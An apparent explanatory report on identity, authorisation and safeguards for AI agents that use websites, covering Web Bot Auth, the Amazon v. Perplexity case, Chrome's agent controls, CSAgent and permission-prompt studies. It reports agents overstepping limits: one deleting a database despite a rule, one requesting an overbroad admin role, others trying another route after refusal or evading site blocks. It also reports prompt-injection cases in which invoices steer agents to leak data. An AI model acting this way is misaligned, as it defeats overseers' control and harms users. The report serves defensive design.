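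AWS recommends a dedicated role for each type of agent, with a recognisable name and a tag that marks it as an agent's. It also recommends an organisation-wide rule that prevents anything with that tag from taking on a role meant for people. AWS now advises against reusing a person's role for an agent. In the Cost Explorer case, a dedicated role would have prevented Kiro from inheriting its engineer's access, although an administrator could still have given the new role permission to delete the environment.

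When an agent acts for a user, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the AWS service for running agents, checks the user's token and issues a new one that identifies both the agent and the user. It also stores tokens for outside services separately for each agent and user, so an agent can't use one customer's token while working for another.

Microsoft's identity service offers similar choices. Microsoft recommends delegated access for data that belongs to a user, so that the agent can't see more than the user can. For a background job with nobody signed in, it recommends letting the program act as itself with only the permissions it needs. It also offers an "agent identity" for customers who want to manage an agent's access, lifetime and records separately from those of other programs.

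Microsoft explains these options mainly for agents that call tools and programming interfaces. An agent could have a well-managed identity at Microsoft or AWS and still need a username and password for the clerk's accounting application. South adds that different vendors' identity systems have limited ability to work together. A company that uses several vendors may therefore have to manage several identities for one agent, plus an ordinary account on each website it visits.

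### Agents that work for consumers

A consumer has no employer to create an account for an agent, and a second account often wouldn't help. If someone wants an agent to reorder last month's groceries, the order history, address and payment card are in their own account, and a new one would be empty. Some services let the account owner invite another person with limited access, as with a shared calendar, and an agent could use such an invitation, but a shop or bank may not offer this.

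OAuth works for consumers when the service has a programming interface and offers suitable scopes. Otherwise, consumers usually share a login. NIST notes that companies have little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent and may struggle to distinguish the agent from a person. NIST expects people to continue sharing credentials unless the secure method is also easy.

The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is working on such a method. On April 28, it announced a working group on agent authentication, with leaders from companies including Google, OpenAI and Amazon (FIDO Alliance, 2026). The alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes the aim as letting an agent sign in for a user without holding the user's credentials, in a way the user can inspect and revoke. The group also wants to clearly distinguish the user's actions from the agent's.

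In August, NIST described work on authenticators for agents as still in its early phases. Even a finished standard would help only after websites adopted it, and a shop that would rather deal with customers directly than through agents may be slow to do so.

This may happen sooner for payments, because shops, card companies and banks all want proof of what the customer approved. A second FIDO Alliance group is working on payments by agents, starting partly from Google's Agent Payments Protocol. South explains that under this protocol, the customer signs a digital record of the instruction and then another approving the specific purchase. For a task approved in advance, the agent can create the second record itself, but only if the purchase exactly meets the conditions in the first. A shop could then check whose agent was making the purchase and whether the customer had authorised it.

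### Identity is not authority

Forbes, who runs a technology company, makes the main objection to all this in a comment under NIST's August post, titled "Identity Is Not Authority". Forbes argues that even after a system has identified an agent and granted it access, the system must still establish before each action that the agent has authority to take it, and that the action should not go ahead otherwise.

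NIST acknowledges that moving to modern authorisation systems doesn't automatically fix overly broad access, and that an agent with strict limits may still look for stray credentials that give it more access. Otsuka and colleagues argue that a credential can confirm what an agent is but can't guarantee what it will do, because the same model can respond differently to the same input.

The objection is correct, but it's a weaker argument against separate accounts than it may seem. When an agent uses a programming interface, a company can limit its permissions without giving it a separate identity, because the token sets the limits. On a website, permissions usually belong to the account. While the agent uses the clerk's account, the accounting application can't let the clerk change bank details but block the agent from doing so. A separate account makes this possible, but the administrator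 still has to give it a role without permission to change bank details.

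## Can a website tell the agent from the user, and must it be told?

An agent that shops for a consumer normally uses the consumer's account, and the shop may have no reliable way to tell the agent from the consumer. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity because the agent in its Comet browser shopped on Amazon without identifying itself as an agent.

### What the website receives

When an agent works in the user's own browser, its requests carry the same session cookie and come from the same network address as the user's. They also carry a user-agent string, a line of text that gives the name and version of the browser or other program. Nobody checks this string, so a program can put any text in it. Browsers have imitated each other for so long that Chrome's string also contains the names Mozilla and Safari.

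Scripts on a page can still help a site detect an agent by recording how fast somebody types or whether the pointer moves between clicks, although a person who uses autofill and keyboard shortcuts may look odd too. According to *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer to Perplexity, Amazon detected Comet's agent in August 2025 even though Comet presented itself as Google Chrome. The letter doesn't describe the detection method.

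Sites can also ask automated visitors to stay away by listing their names in a file called robots.txt. Compliance is voluntary, and the file doesn't work against a program that has no name of its own. In September 2026, Amazon wanted to keep out Muse, Meta's AI assistant, but Muse had no user-agent name to list, so Amazon relied on its Conditions of Use, as Manic (2026) explains in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*.

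### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that lets a site verify who operates an agent. It builds on an existing method for signing web requests, and works like this:

1. The operator creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key.
2. It publishes the public key in a directory at a standard address on its website.
3. The agent's software uses the private key to sign chosen parts of each request, such as the name of the site and an expiry time. It also adds a "Signature-Agent" header, which tells the site where to find the directory.
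4. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, whoever sent the request had the operator's private key.

The explainer *web-bot-auth* reports that Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, already checks these signatures and recommends that they expire after about a minute, so that a thief who copied a signed request would have little time to reuse it. A companion proposal, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let operators publish a description of each agent, including its purpose and expected traffic.

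The standard isn't finished. In June, Meunier and Major (2026), who work for Cloudflare and Google, published a version called *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, then took over the work. Its own version, *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (IETF, 2026), was still a draft in September, although the group had planned to submit its specifications for approval by the end of April.

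A valid signature identifies the operator but grants no permission in the user's account. If the clerk's agent signed its requests, the signature would show the accounting application which company ran the agent, but not that the clerk wanted only drafts. Limiting the agent to drafts would still require a delegation token or an account with a restricted role.

A missing signature doesn't mean that a person is at the keyboard, because an agent can omit the signature to pass for a person. Signing is harder to arrange for an agent in the user's own browser. If the operator put one private key in every copy of its browser, somebody would probably extract it and use it to sign other traffic. An operator that runs the browser on its own servers can keep the key there.

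| What the site receives | What it shows | How far the site can rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Session cookie | Which account is logged in | Well, but it doesn't show who is using the account |
| Network address | Where the connection comes from | An agent in the user's browser has the user's address |
| User-agent string | What the program calls itself | Any program can send any name |
| Web Bot Auth signature | Whose key signed the request | Well, if the operator keeps the key secret, but an agent can leave it out |

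### How Comet shops on Amazon

Comet is a browser that runs on the user's computer, much like Chrome, and has an optional agent called the Assistant. According to the appeals court's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), when a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The judges also wrote that only the browser exchanges data with Amazon, quoting a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and others (2026), who supported Perplexity.

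Perplexity's Comet agent shops in the customer's own Amazon account. Kaba writes that in November 2024 an earlier Perplexity feature, "Buy with Pro", placed customers' orders through a small number of Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon objected, partly because customers might have trouble returning goods. It says Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep AI agents out of the store until the two companies had reached terms.

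Before Comet's release and again afterwards, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Amazon wanted the Assistant to identify itself in the user-agent string, which would also have let Amazon block it. Perplexity refused. According to the complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it. The two companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string to avoid the block.

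Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats "bullying", Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Perplexity argued that its agent didn't need to identify itself because an agent inherits its user's permissions. That argument doesn't settle who may decide how a customer uses an account. The customer may have agreed to let the agent in, but also agreed to Amazon's Conditions of Use, which Amazon says require agents to identify themselves.

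### The injunction and the appeal

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, or beyond what it was authorised to do, and obtained information from the computer. It also had to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

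On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stop using Comet's agent to shop on Amazon while the case continued (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots*, 2026). She found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". On this view, the customer's consent isn't enough once the site has refused. At the hearing, she had indicated that the decision was a close call. She suspended the order for seven days so that Perplexity could appeal, and the appeals court kept it on hold.

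The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, cancelled the injunction on August 4. Three judges concluded that Amazon would probably lose because Perplexity had not "accessed" Amazon's computers, so they did not decide whether Amazon's refusal outweighed the customer's consent.

Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address at checkout without Apple entering Amazon's computers. Amazon answered that Safari doesn't choose where to go next, whereas the Assistant acts autonomously on instructions from Perplexity's servers. Safari is a poor comparison for what the Assistant does, but a better one for which computers connect to Amazon.

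Judge Smith, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that the CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person or a company. The Assistant is neither, so the question was whether Perplexity had used it as a tool to access Amazon's computers. The judges concluded that the user had accessed them with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity had not done so merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

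The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The rule applies even though Amazon's suit was civil, because the CFAA is mainly a criminal statute. If Perplexity had broken the law by helping customers shop, the customers might have been guilty of assisting it, and the judges doubted that Congress had wanted that. California's law defines access more broadly, to include causing input to a computer, but liability still depends on which person caused the input. Amazon's claim under that law failed for the same reason.

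An injunction also requires a likelihood of serious harm, and Amazon presented little evidence of it. Amazon argued that the Assistant might miss the best price or delivery option, which the judges considered too abstract. Only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. This lack of evidence doesn't establish that Comet is safe.

### Why Power Ventures lost and Perplexity won

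Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power ran a website that showed a person's contacts from several social networks on one page. In a promotion, it rewarded users for inviting friends and caused messages to go out to those friends within Facebook. Power carried on after Facebook sent a letter ordering it to stop, and the court held it liable under the same part of the CFAA, even though the users had agreed to share the promotion.

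Like Power, Perplexity had its users' consent and continued after the site told it to stop. Smith's opinion distinguishes the cases mainly on the ground that the 2016 judges assumed Power had accessed Facebook's computers and discussed only whether that access was authorised. Their description implied that Power itself had entered Facebook's servers, whereas Perplexity doesn't communicate directly with Amazon's. The opinion says the cases differ in "several respects" but explains little else, so it is hard to say how much a company can do before a court would treat it like Power.

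The judges also didn't fully accept Perplexity's preferred precedent, *Meta v. BrandTotal*, in which a court in California refused to apply the CFAA to a browser extension that collected data Facebook had already sent to its users. That extension was passive, while the Assistant actively moves around the site. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) called the original injunction "shockingly poor" and welcomed the appeal decision, but noted that it left *Power Ventures* in place.

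### Amazon changes its argument

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On September 10, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban, MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law than on hacking law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted. If the accusation concerns which computers connect to Amazon, it could matter a great deal, because the August decision depends on that fact.

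The change of argument follows from what the judges left open. They were deciding whether to keep a temporary order, on limited evidence and before any trial, and they considered only the CFAA and its Californian counterpart. They didn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for what the Assistant does, and they noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with users. The decision concerns an agent that follows a user's directions in a browser on the user's own machine. The judges said they were not addressing cases where Perplexity controls the Assistant in some other way that lets it enter Amazon's servers.

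On September 20, Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon had blocked Muse after asking Meta to remove Amazon from the assistant. Customers who sent Muse to the store got a pop-up saying that an unauthorised agent violated the Conditions of Use they had agreed to. So Perplexity's success in court did not oblige Amazon to let any agent in.

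Amazon objected that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because what users share goes into secure storage that the agent can use but not see. A credential broker offers the same kind of protection, but a shop may still object to another company storing the password.

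### An agent on its maker's servers

No court in this case had to decide how the CFAA treats an agent that runs in a remote browser, where the agent maker's computer connects to the site and holds the login. What follows is therefore an inference from the opinion.

The judges stressed that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. A company that runs the browser in its own data centre can't make that argument, because its machines send every request and receive every page. Its case would look more like Power Ventures, especially if the site had already told it to stop. "Buy with Pro" would be harder still to defend as the user's own access, because the Amazon accounts also belonged to Perplexity.

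The maker can reply that the user still chose the task and the account, and merely rented a computer to do it on. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, recalls a case that points in this direction. The cable company Cablevision offered video recording as a service, and the court held that its customers made the copies because they pressed the button. Goldman also mentions a case that points the other way. RMG supplied software to ticket brokers and, on his reading, relayed their requests through its own network addresses to make them harder to block. Ticketmaster sued RMG and won on several legal theories.

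Together, these cases suggest that a remote browser carries more legal risk for its maker than a local one, and that disguising where requests come from would add to that risk. The size of the added risk is unclear. Goldman expects courts to look closely at what agent makers do to help their users, and warns that the line between the user's act and the company's is undefined.

### Should an agent have to announce itself?

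Amazon's case for disclosure is partly about security. Kaba cites an attack called CometJacking, in which one click could turn Comet's agent against its user and steal data. If agents identified themselves, a site could pause every session of a vulnerable agent without affecting other customers. It could also tell whether an agent or the user took an action. If a customer disputes an order that an agent placed, the shop could then ask the agent's maker for its records. A bank has even more reason to want to know who acted, because it may not be able to reverse a payment.

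Amazon also argues that food delivery apps deal openly with restaurants, and that restaurants can choose not to take part. The analogy is imperfect because a delivery app is a separate business with its own couriers, while Comet's agent works in the customer's account. The agent is more like a friend who collects an order under the customer's name, and most restaurants would not expect that friend to say they aren't the customer.

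The main argument against disclosure is that it makes agents easy for sites to shut out, as some already do. In November 2025, Modern Retail (2025) reported that Amazon had added a rule against "ChatGPT-User", the name ChatGPT gives when it fetches live information from websites. Amazon has its own AI shopping tools, and Digital Watch's *Perplexity's Comet hits Amazon's policy wall* notes that critics fear such rules protect its business from competitors. One of Amazon's complaints about Muse, that agents bypass the personalised recommendations on its pages, supports these fears. A customer may want an agent in order to avoid those recommendations.

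The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union argued in a brief for Perplexity that Amazon's reading of the hacking laws would discourage journalism and research in the public interest (summarised by the Knight Institute in *Amazon v. Perplexity AI*, 2026). For example, a reporter might use an automated tool to check whether a shop charges different customers different prices, and a shop that does would have reason to block the tool. This is an argument against treating unwanted visitors as hackers, but it doesn't show that a shopping agent should be able to pass as a person.

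Goldman sees problems whichever way the law goes. If websites can easily forbid agents in their terms, ordinary people may break rules they have never read. But Amazon had made its wishes clear, and website operators need the power to keep out attackers, even if they will sometimes claim more power than they need.

Much of the disagreement arises because the same label is used both to identify an agent and to exclude it. The case for identification is strong for actions that are costly or hard to undo, such as payments and account changes, and weaker for reading prices. Agent makers would have less reason to hide their agents if sites promised to admit identified ones for routine tasks. Neither Web Bot Auth nor the August decision requires sites to admit them, and the decision creates no right for an agent to stay anonymous. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves, and the courts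 have not yet ruled on whether Perplexity is liable for ignoring those terms.

### What this changes in the design

Where an agent runs can affect both who is legally responsible for its access and whether a site lets it in. Running the agent locally in the user's everyday browser did well in court, but it also gives the agent the most authority it doesn't need. A remote browser usually gives less of this excess authority, but its maker is in a weaker legal position, and a site may distrust a connection from a data centre.

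The clerk's company can avoid most of this conflict by running the agent on one of its own computers, in a fresh browser profile with no bank login. The requests would then come from the customer's machine, as they do with Comet. The accounting vendor's terms would still bind the company, and they matter more here than the CFAA does.

Before building anything, the company should ask the vendor whether it allows automated use and how the agent should identify itself. A named account may be enough. If the vendor wants signed requests, the company needs an agent whose software supports them and someone to look after the key. If the vendor says no, the company finds out before it has done the work of building the agent.

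Permission can also change, as it did for Muse's users over a weekend. When the agent meets a block, it should stop and notify the clerk, who can enter that day's invoices by hand. It should not try another browser or a different user-agent string. Kaba's letter cites a line from *Power Ventures* that "technological gamesmanship" is no excuse once a site has withdrawn permission. An agent that looks for a way around a block could supply evidence for such a claim even if nobody at the company decided to evade the block.

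## What can limit an agent once it is logged in?

Even if the accounting vendor allows automated use, the agent can do everything that its account's role permits. A narrower role is the simplest remedy where the application offers one. Otherwise, a company can try to stop the agent at several points between the model's decision and the change it causes:

| Limit | Where it acts | What it could stop in the clerk's case | What gets past it |
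|---|---|---|---|
| Separate profile or machine | Around the browser | Use of the bank portal or the clerk's files | Anything the remaining sessions allow |
| List of permitted sites | Between the browser and websites | A visit to the bank, even with a session open | Misuse of a permitted site |
| Policy check | Before each action | A change to a supplier's bank details | Whatever the policy leaves out |
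| Human approval | Before chosen actions | A message the clerk recognises as wrong | Whatever the clerk approves without reading |
| Commit check | Where the application saves the change | A forbidden change by any registered route | Routes that nobody registered |

### A separate profile or machine

A fresh browser profile, logged in only to the mail service and the accounting application, removes the ten surplus effects at the bank but leaves the other 25. But the profile is still on the clerk's computer, so an agent that can also open files or run commands may get out of it. A sandbox is stricter, because a program inside it can reach only what somebody has put there. NIST suggests running local agents in a tightly controlled container, a common type of sandbox. If the PocketOS agent had worked in a container without the file that held the token, it could not have found the token there.

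Isolation is dependable because nobody has to judge what the agent is trying to do. If the sandbox has no bank session, the agent can't misuse one. But the sandbox has to contain whatever the task needs, which for the clerk's agent means two logged-in sessions. The sandbox doesn't make it any harder for the agent to change a supplier's bank details inside the accounting application.

### A list of permitted sites

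A browser can also keep an agent away from sites where the user is logged in. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google's browser does this by sorting origins into two sets for each task. The agent may read pages from the read-only set, and may also click and type on pages from the read-writable set. The model doesn't see frames from any other origin, such as an advertisement embedded in a page.

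A gating function decides which origins are relevant to the task. It isn't exposed to untrusted web content, so text on a page can't directly cause it to add a site. Chrome checks a new origin both when the agent requests it and when a page sends the browser there. The second check should help with the problem Meng and colleagues found, where an agent blocked from visiting Hacker News directly got there through a search result.

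An agent could leak data by requesting a web address, so addresses need a separate check. If the agent put the company's bank balance in an address on an attacker's site, the attacker would receive the balance with the request. Chrome therefore allows addresses written by the model only if they are known and public.

Parker acknowledges that the first version of this system tracked only the read-writable set, so it lacked the design's separate control on reading. A later Google post, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), describes the restriction to task-relevant origins as part of Chrome's auto browse but doesn't mention the two sets. Neither post reports how often the gating function admits a site it should have refused.

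In the clerk's everyday browser, this restriction should keep the agent out of the bank portal. Chrome also asks the user before the agent enters any site on a list of sensitive sites, which includes banks. The restriction has much less effect within the two services the agent needs. Opening an email usually takes a click, so the mail service would have to be in the read-writable set, and the agent could then send email too. "Save draft" and "Submit" are on the same site, so a list of sites can't allow one and block the other.

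The list does limit where stolen data can go. If an invoice told the agent to paste purchase orders into a form on the attacker's website, Chrome should refuse to open the site. If the invoice told the agent to email the purchase orders instead, the list wouldn't block it, because the mail service would already be on the list. Chrome would then depend on its other defences, which include scanning each page for prompt injections, checking each action the agent proposes, and trying to pause for the user before the agent sends a message.

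Chrome has to assess relevance again for each task. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a more predictable option for business customers, whose administrators can set a fixed list of sites that the agent may visit. A fixed list suits an agent that uses the same two services every day, but it would hinder a shopping agent that has to find shops that aren't on the list.

Chrome's business version also applies an employer's existing access rules to the agent, so the agent can't open anything the employee isn't allowed to open. This is a sensible upper limit, but it still gives the clerk's agent far too much access.

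### A check before each action

To allow some actions on a site and block others, a program has to check each action before it happens. Chrome uses a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which can veto an action that doesn't serve the user's goal. The critic receives a description of the proposed action without the untrusted page content. This makes it harder to trick, but Parker acknowledges that it has less context. If the description said only that the agent was saving a supplier's record, the critic might not be able to tell a corrected phone number from a new bank account.

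Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar check called auto mode. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a Claude agent at the company was setting up read-only access to billing data when it tried to use a role with full administrative control. Auto mode caught that the role gave more access than the task needed.

Anthropic also hired Trajectory Labs to attack its agents with prompt injections. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. The check explains only a little of this result, because attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average when Anthropic's latest models ran without it. The attackers had tuned their prompts against an older Claude model, so prompts written for the newer ones might work better.

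Both of these checks rely on a model's judgement at the moment of action. The alternative is to write the rules beforehand.

### How CSAgent turns a click into a rule

Gong and colleagues proposed the CSAgent system in 2025 and revised it in 2026. With CSAgent, an application's developers write its access policies during development, usually with a language model's help. A service in the operating system then applies those policies whenever an agent uses the application.

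CSAgent looks up each policy by function and by the user's intent, because the same function can be safe for one purpose and dangerous for another. The paper gives the example of deleting a file:

| User's intent | Conditions for deleting the file |
|---|---|
| Clean up temporary files | It is in a temporary directory and is old enough |
| Remove a specific file | The user named it, and it isn't critical to the system |
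| Organise files in bulk | It is a verified duplicate or out of date, and a recent backup exists |

CSAgent allows a function only when every rule for that function under the given intent is true. A rule compares a current value with a fixed value or with another current value. Current values can come from the user's request, the state of the system, the agent's earlier actions, or what the agent is about to enter. Harmless functions, such as reading the time, need no rules, while dangerous ones, such as resetting the system, always need the user's confirmation.

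For a command or a programming interface, the function is usually clear from its name and documentation. A click could mean anything, so CSAgent has to recover the function from the application's source code:

1. A language model searches the code for event handlers, the pieces of code that run when someone uses a button or another control. It records the identifier of each control.
2. A program-analysis tool traces what each handler calls, which shows what the control does.
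3. A language model predicts why a user might want each function, then drafts rules for each of those intents. Developers can correct the drafts.
4. When a user gives the agent a task, another model selects the matching intents from the list. It works from the user's request and does so while the agent is starting on the task.
5. When the agent wants to click on a point, CSAgent finds the control at that point in an outline of the screen. The control's identifier leads to the function and its policy.
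6. CSAgent checks the rules before the click goes ahead. If a rule fails, it asks the user to decide or gives the agent a hint about the problem.

This is more reliable than a rule about screen coordinates, because a button normally keeps its identifier when it moves. For the clerk's task, a policy might allow the agent to save a draft only for a supplier already on file. If the policy for changing bank details didn't list entering invoices as an intent, CSAgent would stop the change and ask the clerk. It would still let the agent save a draft with the wrong amount, unless a rule compared the amount with the purchase order.

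### Why write the policies in advance?

Some earlier systems have a model write new rules for each task while the agent is running. To see how consistent such rules are, Gong and colleagues had a model generate policies several times for the same functions. They set the model's temperature, which controls randomness in its output, to 0, but the average similarity between the policies was still only about 0.76. Similarity was 0.91 for the structure of the rules but just 0.60 for their meaning.

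Two clerks who make the same request could therefore get different protection, and correcting a bad rule for one wouldn't help the other. With a policy written in advance, every user gets the same rules, and developers can improve them in one place. But if the developers overlook a dangerous function, every agent that uses the application has the same gap.

### How well did CSAgent work?

Gong and colleagues used three benchmarks, one for each way an agent can operate a computer:

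| Benchmark | How the agent works | Attacks that succeeded with CSAgent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentBench | Command line | 0.11% |
| AgentDojo | Programming interface | 1.97% |
| AndroidWorld | Phone screen | 1.21% |

The paper reports that CSAgent blocked over 99.36% of attacks. That figure comes from the geometric mean of the three attack success rates, 0.64%, which the very low AgentBench rate pulls down. The ordinary average is about 1.1%, which would mean CSAgent blocked about 98.9%. By either average, it did better than the comparison system, which wrote its rules during the task and let through 4.82% of the AgentDojo attacks and 5.09% of the AndroidWorld ones.

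For computer-using agents, AndroidWorld is the most relevant of the three. Its security test paired user requests with actions that didn't match them and checked whether CSAgent detected this. No attacker tried to mislead a working agent. The mismatch test is a fair test of the rules, but it provides little evidence of how CSAgent would handle an attacker who keeps to actions the rules allow, such as a supplier who inflates the amount on an invoice.

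On average, the protection added 6.83% to latency and reduced utility, the share of tasks the agent could complete, by 9.33%, but the results differed greatly between benchmarks. On AgentBench and AndroidWorld, both figures were below 5%. On AgentDojo, latency rose by 48.46%, and in its Slack tests the share of tasks that agents completed while under attack fell from 64.76% to 18.10%.

Task completion fell most on AgentDojo because many of its tasks depend on emails or web pages, which the researchers had classed as untrusted. CSAgent blocked actions that relied on them, and the test ended each task at the first block. In practice, a user could approve the action and let the agent continue.

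The clerk's job is much more like the AgentDojo tasks than like changing a phone setting, because every amount the agent enters comes from an email. A strict policy might interrupt the clerk at every invoice, while a looser one would mean trusting what suppliers write.

CSAgent assumes that the user's instructions are honest, and that the operating system, the applications and the program running the agent work correctly and supply accurate values. It treats only the model as potentially unreliable. Gong and colleagues prove that no unsafe operation can run if the policies contain every condition needed for safety. They acknowledge that fully correct and complete policies are unrealistic.

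Incomplete policies let some attacks through on AgentBench and AndroidWorld. After one round of corrections, CSAgent blocked all of them. That is encouraging for maintenance, but we don't know how many gaps the tests missed.

A more basic problem for the clerk's company is that it doesn't have the accounting application's source code. Gong and colleagues say their method can work for websites but expect it to be less effective there, partly because web environments are more fragmented. The accounting vendor has the code and could write the policies, but a vendor willing to do that could probably create a restricted role for agents with less effort.

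### Human approval and consent fatigue

When neither a role nor a rule determines whether an action is allowed, most products ask the user. NIST warns that relying on this too heavily leads to consent fatigue, in which people approve requests out of habit. It compares the problem to an attack on two-factor logins in which the attacker keeps sending login requests to the victim's phone until the victim accepts one. An agent that keeps asking can have the same effect without any attacker. Habitual approval also undermines accountability, because the log records approvals that nobody thought about.

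Anthropic tested permission prompts with 1,053 paid testers doing coding work. In each session, it replaced one ordinary prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

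Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and a clerk responsible for real payments might read more carefully. The drop after 50 prompts may be partly due to which testers got that far. Even so, 13.6% is low enough that a company shouldn't count on approvals to catch a rare, serious mistake.

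Smaller studies describe the same habit. Of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. Automatic approval played a part in 80 cases. In 31 cases, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

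It would be even harder to judge a request to approve "click at (405, 157)", so it matters what the approval prompt shows. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the clerk's job. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains more than the totals.

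In their experiment, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about requests of this kind. With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. When the prompt also explained the combined result of the earlier steps and the new one, they approved 24.2%. Most of this improvement came from giving people more information. A plain log with the same facts in time order reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%, and the difference between the log and the explanation could be due to chance.

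Better prompts also take longer to read. The median decision took 33 seconds with the explanation and 16 with the ordinary prompt. At 33 seconds each, approving 20 drafts would take the clerk about 11 minutes, which might not save much time over typing them in. People would still approve almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

### Approving a plan once

NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one way to reduce consent fatigue. The user reviews the agent's plan and approves it once, and the agent asks again only if it needs to go beyond that plan.

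Claude in Chrome works this way in its older side panel. According to Anthropic, Claude first shows the user which websites it will visit and how it will approach the task. Once the user approves the plan, Claude can follow it without further prompts, but must ask before visiting another site, downloading a file or entering sensitive information. Some actions, including purchases and permanent deletions, are forbidden even with the user's approval. The newer side panel has no such plan and by default checks each action automatically, so Anthropic appears to be relying more on automatic checks than on plans.

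Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. This is some evidence that they read the plans and take them more seriously, although a programmer may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than unsafe.

A system can also reuse an approval, so that it stops asking about requests inside a boundary the user has accepted. *Options, Not Clicks* describes such a system. Participants chose "Always Allow" 46.3% of the time when it applied only within such a boundary, compared with 13.3% when it covered a whole tool. The system allowed 41.9% of requests based on an earlier approval. The study had only 16 participants, so these results are preliminary.

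*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that advance approval can also go wrong. In the study, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who approved every action separately blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

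Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private data. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the people who decided every time.

Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, people approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent was about to act. They then approved most of the unwanted actions they saw. Yan doesn't establish why this group approved more. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk.

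A plan should contain real decisions about what the agent may do. For example, the clerk could approve a plan each morning that lets the agent read the invoice folder and save up to 30 drafts for suppliers already on file. The agent would change nothing else and would leave anything unusual for the clerk. An instruction such as "ask before changing a supplier's record" would bring back the prompts the plan was meant to replace.

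Something outside the model also has to enforce each part of the plan. A site list can restrict the agent to the two services, but only a policy check or a suitable role can stop it from changing a supplier's record. Without that enforcement, the plan is only an instruction, which the agent can break, like the rule against destructive commands that the PocketOS agent quoted after deleting the database.

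### A check where the change takes effect

A check on one button doesn't help if the agent can cause the same effect some other way. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to give someone read access to a particular code repository. The dialog for granting access has a guard, but a typed command makes the same change without passing through it, so the agent could use the command to grant access that the guard would have blocked.

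Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, described agents that tried another way after the user had refused permission. The same can happen on a website with no programming interface. Suppose the clerk's accounting application lets users change a supplier's bank details either on the supplier's page or by uploading a spreadsheet. A guard on that page's "Save" button would not stop an agent from changing them through the spreadsheet.

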